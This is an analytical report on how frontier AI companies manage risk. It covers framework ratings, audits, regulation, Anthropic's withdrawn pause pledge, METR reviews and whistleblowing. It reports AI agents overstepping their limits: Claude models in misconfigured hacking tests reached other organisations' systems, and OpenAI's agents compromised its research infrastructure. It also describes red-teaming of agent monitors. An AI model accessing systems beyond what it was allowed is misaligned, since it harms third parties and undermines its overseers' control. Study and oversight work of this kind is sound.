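| Internal audit | Microsoft 50%, Anthropic and G42 25% | Google DeepMind and xAI 10%, the other seven at 0% |
| External audit | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI 10% |
| Risk oversight by the board | Naver and OpenAI 90%, Anthropic 25% | Nine of the twelve at 10% or lower |

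A company that copied the best available provision on every criterion would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could improve their governance by adopting arrangements that other industries have used for decades, but that good methods for measuring some of the risks may not exist yet.

The marks are based on what companies have written, which is a particular problem for judging leadership commitment. xAI earned its 50% partly by stating that it "seriously considers safety and security", which takes almost no effort to write. Similarly, Anthropic's 50% for risk culture rests on compulsory training in information security, which is weak evidence of how its employees behave.

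Companies may also find it easier to make promises they do not expect to have to keep. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest scorer was a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leaders in capability. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that promises yearly external audits in its framework, came third overall. However, SaferAI, which carried out the assessment, had helped to write that framework. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasons for their scores, so readers can check G42's marks.

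The opposite error is just as easy to make. Suppose the medicines company has an excellent risk team that regularly delays launches, but publishes only a page of principles. It would score close to zero, while a competitor that published a detailed plan and ignored it might score 60%. Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices that companies should make public. That justifies using the scores to judge how accountable a company is to outsiders, but not to estimate how likely its models are to cause harm.

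Frameworks also change quickly. The researchers graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. For example, all twelve companies scored 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, but Anthropic's current policy lets reviewers of its Risk Reports publish anything that is not confidential.

Comparing versions of a framework provides some evidence about consistency. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds gave doubling the pace of AI research as an example. Its 2025 replacement mentions only "substantially accelerating" that research. The new version of the framework also allows the company to justify a launch by arguing that it adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework. Neither company published a clear reason. Such changes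 could reflect better knowledge of what is practical, but standards can also loosen through a series of small changes that each have a reason, as happened when NASA's reviewers repeatedly accepted a little more damage to the O-rings.

### Nine companies graded by seven reviewers

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers more than frameworks. Staff at the institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven academics and other specialists then graded each company from A to F in each area, choosing for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

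Five companies appear in both ratings:

| Company | Framework score, overall | Framework score, governance | Index grade, overall | Index grade, governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C− |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |

The other four companies in the index, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, received a D− or an F overall.

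xAI's governance score is higher than Google DeepMind's in one rating and its grade is much lower in the other. The index covers company structure and whistleblowing as well as written frameworks, and its reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. This fits decoupling, since xAI's written statements on leadership and culture scored well. But xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers may have missed work that it keeps private.

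The survey asked 34 questions about matters that companies often do not publish, including whistleblowing policies and the use of new models inside the company. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, and they took the top five places in the index. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but replying also gives the reviewers more evidence to credit, and taking part is one of the 37 indicators. The advantage from replying is not always large, since Z.ai scored 0.88 on the index's scale of 0 to 4.3 and Alibaba Cloud, which did not reply, scored 0.87.

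The overall grades are a poor measure of risk management because they also cover user privacy, military contracts and whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, which is a political position. The governance grade is more relevant, though it is based on only four indicators. The institute averages the reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot tell whether all seven gave Anthropic a B or disagreed widely.

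Both ratings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they draw on the same frameworks, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than independent ratings would give. There are too few companies and serious incidents to tell from either rating whether a developer with a B causes less harm than one with a D+.

Some of the index's criticisms are more useful than its grades because a company could act on them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can decide without the group. The reviewers want OpenAI to remove that power. They could not identify any body inside Google DeepMind able to stop a launch independently of the executives.

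### What auditors would cost

Schuett, who proposed the three lines model for AI companies, later argued that frontier AI developers need internal audit in particular. Outside testers can examine a model, but they seldom see whether the company follows its own procedures. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) summarises the difficulties Schuett expected: audits could delay launches, few auditors understand the technology, and it is hard for auditors to remain independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders.

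Gomez and colleagues work out the choices in more detail. They distinguish three things that auditors could examine, and estimate the cost of each:

| What auditors examine | Example | Cost | Delay to launches | How quickly the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether safety filters withstand attempts to get round them | High | High | Quickly |
| The systems around it | Who can access an unreleased model, and whether alarms work | Medium | Medium | Moderately quickly |
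| Governance | Who can overrule a safety decision | Low | Low | Slowly |

These estimates are the researchers' judgements, not trial results. They are plausible, because attackers invent new ways round a model's filters much faster than a company redesigns its committees. But a company that bought only the cheapest kind of audit could miss serious faults. Microsoft's forgotten signing key, for example, was a fault in the systems around its products, and auditors who read only committee papers would probably not have found it. Gomez and colleagues see most promise in combining all three kinds of audit, which costs the most but lets one kind catch what another misses.

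Frequent model releases add to the expense of auditing. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. At that rate, a company that audited its models once a year would release about three between audits. More frequent audits would keep up better, but they would take time from the safety staff who test the models.

Auditors also need access to secrets. They can check a company's rules from policies and organisation charts, but to learn whether staff follow them they may need logs, computer code and test results. Every extra person with access makes a leak more likely. Using an in-house team instead of an outside firm reduces this risk by keeping secrets inside the company, but the team is less independent because it depends on the company for its pay. Gomez and colleagues favour a compromise in which a chief auditor inside the company brings in outside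 specialists. The specialists could see only what they needed, or inspect sensitive material in a secure room without taking copies away.

### Who can say no to a launch

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed that frontier AI developers appoint a chief risk officer, the executive who leads the second line. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest existing post that Stelling and colleagues found, but it combines several roles, and an officer who shares responsibility for a launch is poorly placed to challenge it. The officer approves decisions about models, oversees the policy, proposes changes to it and interprets it in unclear cases. The officer and the chief executive also give final approval to each Risk Report. The board and the trust receive the report afterwards, and must approve it only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that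 other developers' models make its own contribution to the risk small.

A chief risk officer's salary would be a tiny expense for such a company. The larger drawbacks are that the officer would delay launches, including some that would have been harmless, and that the chief executive would give up power. It is unclear whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, because none of the studies of executives and data breaches tested a chief risk officer at an AI developer.

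### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect society on a large scale. A company can show that it complies by signing up to a Code of Practice, under which it must send its framework to the EU's AI Office. Commitment 8 of the code requires companies to decide internally who oversees, manages and monitors these risks, and who checks that the whole process is adequate. The board or an equivalent body must receive the results of that check. Gomez and colleagues note that a company can choose whether insiders or outsiders carry out the check.

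The code also asks companies to give these people enough resources and to promote a healthy risk culture. It suggests signs of such a culture, including leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions, and reporting channels that employees use. Checking that employees use a channel is more demanding than requiring one to exist, and it fits the finding that companies with busier internal hotlines face fewer lawsuits.

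California's SB 53 requires large frontier AI developers to publish their frameworks and to cover models they use only internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Knight Capital paid twelve times that maximum for its faulty trading controls. The law gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but it may also encourage them to make vaguer ones, with "may" in place of "will", because these are harder to violate.

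### What six companies have promised

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Instead, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The accord's four parts are internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

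The companies agreed dates at a meeting on 3 December, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI. By 31 December each company must form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. It must also announce by then how it will introduce controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review their compliance.

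On paper, these commitments would fill some of the largest gaps in the 2025 ratings, such as external audit, where Google DeepMind and Meta each scored 10%. But a company can meet the December deadline by naming a team and signing a contract, which is success at the first level. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

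The terms of the contracts with auditors will matter more than when they are signed. Anthropic already promises that the organisations reviewing its Risk Reports will have no financial interest in the company and will not depend entirely on AI developers for their income. It must also show them the full report, except what it has to withhold for legal reasons, and ask them to publish their findings. The deadlines agreed in December include no such conditions, so a company could meet them by hiring an auditor who sees only what executives select and reports only to them.

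## How frontier AI developers have acted on their rules

AI companies had made promises to the White House before the accord of September 2026. In July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that each of the 16 had kept its commitments.

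### What sixteen companies could show for their promises

The researchers split the commitments into 30 indicators, using the wording the companies had agreed to. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Working separately, two researchers scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

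OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). The average was 53.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did best on things they had commercial reasons to publish:

| What the company had to show | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It shares safety information with other companies | 9 |
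| Its adversarial testing covers every risk area in the commitments | 2 |
| It shares non-public safety information with the government | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety team resources or authority | 2 |
| It has a programme for detecting insider threats | 1 |

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none scored above 66.7%. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the higher figure is impossible because eleven zeros and five scores of at most 66.7% average no more than 20.8%. Some of the zeros are less alarming because several signatories mostly do not develop models.

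The indicator on trust and safety teams comes closest to measuring executive commitment. Of the developers assessed, including OpenAI, only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer that scored 36.7% overall, earned that point.

These scores are based on company statements, so they can be too low or too high. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. But Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The scores also don't measure whether the pledges changed anything. OpenAI, for example, might have done the same things without signing. The researchers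 recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they did to keep it and whether they would have done so anyway.

### A rule that restricted a release

Anthropic's safety policy has affected at least one decision about releasing models. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, to models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the models' answers and block dangerous content.

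Anthropic could not establish that its models had crossed the relevant threshold. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. Its rule reached the third level of success because it changed a release while the evidence was still uncertain.

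However, this account comes from Anthropic itself. The company believes that its policy pushed it to build better safeguards, but nobody can observe what it would have built without one. Its review of what the policy achieved does not mention a postponed launch. The review also describes the cost of these safeguards as reasonable, so the case does not show how the company behaves when following a rule requires a large sacrifice. At the medicines company, adding a filter to the assistant is much easier than giving up Monday's launch to a competitor.

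### Dropping the promise to pause

The most expensive rule in Anthropic's policy was the promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The company withdrew this promise in February 2026, before it had reached the levels of capability at which it thought the required safeguards might be impossible to provide alone. Anthropic explained the decision with a combination of three problems:

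- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a limit, which weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and in the United States attention had shifted to competitiveness and economic growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, according to which protecting weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require government help.

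Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by setting easy standards for future models. It considered doing so but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose. That counts in the company's favour, because pairing an impressive rule with an undemanding standard is a common form of decoupling. An executive gave TIME a blunter explanation, quoted by Semafor, saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

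Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. Many now expected it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. Mowshowitz also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. Anthropic had hoped that competitors would copy its policy, but they can also follow it in backing away from commitments.

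The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, made the criticism much more prominent in November 2026. It organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers' specific charges include dropping the promise to pause and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The organisers published the statement the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. By 24 November it had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

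The signatories include both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so distrust of Anthropic clearly extends beyond one camp. But their signatures add no new evidence about what the company did, and at least one signatory co-founded a competitor, xAI. The word "quietly" is also hard to defend, since Anthropic announced the change in a long public explanation. A better objection is that employees, customers and lawmakers may have relied on a promise that the company withdrew before it became difficult to keep.

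### When a revised rule is learning and when it is drift

A company can change a bad rule and still be consistent. Suppose the pharmacist at the medicines company finds that the dosage table was out of date and half the answers marked as dangerous were safe. Correcting the marks would be learning, even though it would lower the assistant's error rate without changing the assistant. If the company instead tripled its limit because a competitor had released something worse, it would have learnt about the market but nothing about the danger to children.

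Only one of Anthropic's three problems, the ambiguous thresholds, concerns the danger itself. Ambiguity is a good reason to redraw the thresholds, but uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous does not justify removing the obligation to stop. The other two problems concern governments, competitors and feasibility. They justify removing the obligation only if a pause by one careful company would leave the world less safe, as Anthropic argues. Anthropic may be right, but its argument depends on a forecast of how competitors would behave, and no developer has tested that forecast by pausing.

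Anthropic made this change deliberately and gave reasons, unlike the gradual drift that Vaughan described at NASA. Drift may be easier to find in smaller revisions. The company issued four versions of the policy in the 29 months before the February 2026 rewrite, and four more, including the rewrite, by the end of May. Anthropic's list of versions provides marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, the largest rewrite. Not all the changes have loosened the rules, since in April 2026 Anthropic gave its oversight trust the power to request an outside review.

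A researcher could classify every change to a company's rules since 2023 as tighter or looser, and record how close the company's best model was to the relevant limit at the time. If the company were drifting, limits would tend to loosen just before a model reached them. If it were learning, changes would follow new evidence about the danger, and some would tighten the limits.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models, and that all four gradually reversed these bans between 2024 and 2026. Because these competitors all relaxed the same rule over the same two years, competitive pressure is a more likely explanation than each company independently learning something new about the risks, though there may be good arguments for working with the military.

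### What METR saw and what readers could not

Anthropic's revised policy relies less on fixed promises and more on disclosure and outside review, so the quality of both matters. METR has done several of the reviews, some of which examined the company's practice as well as its documents. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of updates. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, which also found new vulnerabilities.

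Outside review has also exposed weak reasoning. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed but thought the report's evidence inadequate. The report relied partly on a staff survey with too few participants and crude questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

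The most thorough review so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's data included training metrics, computing power and test scores for unreleased models.

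METR saw far more than a reader of published frameworks can, but less than a government investigator can demand. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple was closer to 1.3 or 3. Their main calculation from test scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

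Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

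Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions has some merit, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it could make things worse. But the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much was removed for each purpose. The missing material could be checked without being published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should see the full report. A second reviewer with no ties to Anthropic could also examine the evidence in a secure room and publish only whether it supports METR's conclusions.

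METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told its reviewers. The public version of the August Risk Report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is the threshold in Anthropic's policy. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR used the private version's figures to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator. It suggested that describing the result as roughly 2 would have been more informative than saying it was less than 2.

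The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But reasonable assumptions produce answers from 1.1 to 2.9, so no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. Leaving out that uncertainty turned an estimate close to the limit into a statement that the company was below it. An executive summary would have the same fault if it reported the medicines assistant as "within the limit" without mentioning that the true error rate could be twice the limit.

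Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The assessment may have influenced that decision, although the company gave other reasons.

### How the 2026 test incidents came to light

In METR's assessment, Anthropic knew what it was leaving out. A company can also fail to disclose a problem because it has not noticed it. AI developers test whether their models can break into computer systems, usually with the models' safeguards switched off to measure the full danger. The isolation of the test environment is then the main protection for everyone else. In four tests of Anthropic's Claude models, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, where they gained access to other organisations' systems.

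The dates come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and from Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | One of the four incidents takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models had broken into outside systems |
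| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review records of its cybersecurity tests |
| 30 July | After a search of about 141,000 records, Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reports a separate incident from its own testing of a Claude model, with internet access deliberately switched on |
| August | Anthropic finds records that the first search had missed, and in them the January incident |
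| 9 September | Anthropic publishes the fourth incident, after a search of about 481 million records |

Anthropic had the records of the January incident for about seven months before anyone recognised what they contained. Similarly, Knight Capital's staff received 97 warning emails that nobody had the job of reading. Anthropic began looking only after a competitor disclosed a problem, which is a good argument for sharing incidents across the industry.

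The first search was incomplete because Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly and used an AI agent to find the relevant records. Staff discovered the gap while gathering records to show METR, so the prospect of an outside review exposed an incident before the reviewers had read anything. The wider search flagged 9.2 million records for Claude to examine. It found all four known incidents again and no others as serious, which is some reassurance that it worked. Outsiders could test the search more rigorously by hiding records of invented incidents among the real ones and counting how many it finds.

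One evaluation partner had built all four tests, so a single weakness in its set-up could affect all of them. A company that hires a supplier still needs to check the supplier's work. For example, before each test, an engineer at Anthropic could have tried to reach an outside website from inside the supposedly isolated environment. Security experts quoted by Simmons (2026), in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, also thought the main lesson was the need for ordinary controls like this.

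Anthropic notified the affected organisations and publicly called the incidents partly "a failure of operational security". At the end of August it announced improvements to its security and plans for an independent review by METR, which has also investigated the OpenAI incident. The announcement is the company's own account of its efforts, and regular results from attempts to get out of the test environments would be better evidence that the improvements work. The count rose from three incidents to four because Anthropic searched more thoroughly, so the rise is no reason to think that its testing became more dangerous during the summer.

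### Where employees can take a concern

Employees may notice a problem long before a search of the records would reveal it, but they need somewhere safe to report it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it mainly covers illegal conduct, and many of AI's dangers were not yet covered by any law. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to support open criticism, and to let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked that employees be able to go public without retaliation if those routes failed.

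OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline in April 2024. In January 2026 it published its policy on raising concerns, which covers AI safety as well as breaches of the law or company rules (OpenAI, 2026). The policy prohibits retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general.

The policy meets only some of the letter's demands. When someone reports a possible violation, OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle it. The company may share "certain issues" with the board's audit committee, so an employee who thinks the board knows too little has no guarantee that the report will reach it. Current and former employees must also still keep trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. OpenAI justifies this by citing the importance of its technology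 to national security. But much of the evidence that a model is dangerous may be a trade secret, and an employee would need legal advice to know which disclosures the law protects.

Publishing the policy is success at the first level. How much employees use it is more informative, since Stubben and Welch found fewer lawsuits at companies whose employees reported more, but OpenAI's announcement does not include the number of reports it receives or their outcomes. A company could publish a yearly count of safety concerns, the share that reached the board and the share that changed a decision without revealing trade secrets.

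Some insiders have spoken outside these channels. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. A named researcher who resigns has more at stake than an anonymous critic, but a public resignation does not show whether he tried the internal channels first or how managers responded.

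Severance agreements can also discourage criticism. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's severance agreements once contained hidden clauses against disparaging the company, and that Anthropic backed down only after public criticism of OpenAI for a similar practice. An Anthropic co-founder described the agreements as ambiguous, while former employees cited in the post considered them explicit. The text of the agreements would be better evidence than either description.

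## Which findings carry over to frontier AI developers

Almost none of the evidence on what makes risk management work comes from companies like OpenAI or Anthropic. The best studies took place in hospitals, a phone factory and other ordinary workplaces. Researchers can't repeat most of these studies at frontier AI developers because there are too few developers and too few serious incidents. They can instead reason from causes, since a finding carries over if the mechanism behind it is present at a frontier AI developer and nothing there cancels it.

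Students and NASA staff both rated a manager who escaped disaster by luck about as highly as one who succeeded. This probably reflects a common habit of judgement that AI researchers presumably share, so the finding should carry over. It is less clear whether the phone factory experiment does, because a bad shortcut there would soon have shown up as faulty units, while a skipped safety test may have no visible effect.

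Researchers can judge whether a finding carries over to frontier AI developers only if they know the mechanism behind it. Companies whose internal hotlines receive more reports face fewer lawsuits, but nobody knows why, so it is unclear whether a developer would benefit from encouraging more reports.

### How frontier AI developers differ from the firms studied

Older industries can base their risk limits on long experience. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, although the likelihood of harm also depends on factors such as how many people want to misuse a model. Databases of past AI incidents are not a reliable basis for estimating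 that likelihood, because many rely on voluntary reports and may favour events that attract attention. Many safeguards are also too new for anyone to know how often they fail.

The hazard also changes with each model. The medicines company can use the same dosage table for every version of its assistant, but a new frontier model may have a dangerous ability that its predecessor lacked. Many developers now measure marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise undetected. If each release added 5% to the risk of the one before, and reviewers accepted each increase because it was small, ten releases would raise the risk by 63%. NASA's reviewers similarly came to accept more risk in small steps.

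Competition puts pressure on leaders as well as staff. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). According to The Decoder, Anthropic wants there to be a way to slow or briefly halt work on the most capable models. Both companies have kept building more capable models. Such statements are easy to make, but one would also expect them from leaders who want to slow down and believe that doing so alone would only lose them ground. Most research on executive commitment assumes that leaders could grant the extra time if they chose to.

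A few founders and chief executives hold unusual power. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The three lines model relies on a board that can hold executives to account, so a board is a much weaker check if it cannot enforce its decision to dismiss one.

Many employees join these companies because they believe in the mission. This could make them quicker to report a danger, or quicker to excuse one if they think the world is safer with their company in the lead. No study described here has measured which effect is stronger. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on the lessons of past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out that leading AI experts can choose between employers and do change jobs based on how serious a firm seems about safety. That gives them more leverage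 than engineers whose visas depend on their jobs.

Some of the secrecy at these companies also protects the public, whereas a bank that hides a weak control mainly protects itself. A developer that published every detail of a test on biological weapons could help someone build one.

### Five findings under the test

| Finding | Mechanism | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Executive commitment makes other safety work possible | Leaders control money, staff and launch dates | Carries over |
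| Consistent rules resist drift | A fixed limit keeps one exception from becoming the next baseline | Carries over in part |
| Internal transparency helps a firm prevent harm | Someone who sees a problem tells someone who can act | Carries over in part |
| External transparency makes a firm more careful | Outsiders understand what the firm discloses and can make it pay for bad results | Unknown |
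| Independent checking finds what teams miss | The checker does not depend on the project's success | Carries over |

Leaders of frontier AI developers control what their companies work on. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The pause is much better evidence of leaders' commitment than a statement of support.

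In August OpenAI also restricted work on a model called Astra, which showed signs of critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power OpenAI gave to models of that class fell by 59.2%. But the amount it gave to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall, so the total must have fallen by only about 2%. Executives can therefore stop a dangerous piece of work without slowing the company much. Having to accept a slower company would be a harder test of their commitment.

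Consistency carries over only partly, because a limit written for one model may make no sense for the next. A developer can still keep the same procedure for changing its limits. Kroll and colleagues describe a comparable practice at large internet companies, called site reliability engineering. A team might promise that its service will work 99.9% of the time, which leaves an "error budget" of about 43 minutes of failure in 30 days. Once the team has used up the budget, it postpones new features. Executives can often overrule this, but the process is deliberately burdensome and includes a written review.

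The error budget works because leaders commit to it before they know which launch it will delay. It also helps that failures of an online service cost the company money. Kroll and colleagues argue that when safety conflicts with a firm's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause fits this argument.

Employees of AI developers can fear for their careers like anyone else, so findings about employee silence should apply to them. But a warning can reach the right people and still achieve nothing. According to Kroll and colleagues, the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test showing that rising interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and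 a run by its depositors destroyed it. Findings about internal transparency carry over only partly, mainly because AI agents now do much of the work, so employees see less of it themselves.

It is unknown whether the findings on external transparency carry over to frontier AI developers, because outsiders may be unable to act on what they read. A patient who learns that the medicines assistant makes dangerous errors can stop using it, but someone who avoids a chatbot is no safer from a weapon that another user builds with its help. Regulators could act instead if they understood what developers publish. Kroll and colleagues found little research on whether documentation about AI systems improves safety. Other companies may still learn from these disclosures, as Anthropic did when OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its own test records.

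Independent checking has the most direct support, because METR's reviewers have found new vulnerabilities at OpenAI and Anthropic. The obstacles affect how much checking happens and who sets its terms. Ziosi and colleagues describe early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication. They also cite evidence that testers who see only a model's answers miss risks, although deeper access makes leaks more likely.

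Qualified auditors are also scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the history of product-testing laboratories, which grew once enough companies wanted their services, as grounds for some optimism. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Published findings that the company disliked would be a good sign of the evaluators' independence.

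### When AI agents do much of the work

Research on silence, trust and culture concerns people, who do a shrinking share of the work at these companies. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. The share was under 1% in February, and Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026). Separate copies of Claude graded the tasks, so the estimate depends on the model's judgement of its own role.

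At OpenAI, agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour by mid-August. This figure measures running time rather than useful output, and in the preceding six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports later OpenAI figures, in which agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

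OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Findings about boards, executives and launch decisions should therefore carry over better than findings about the workforce.

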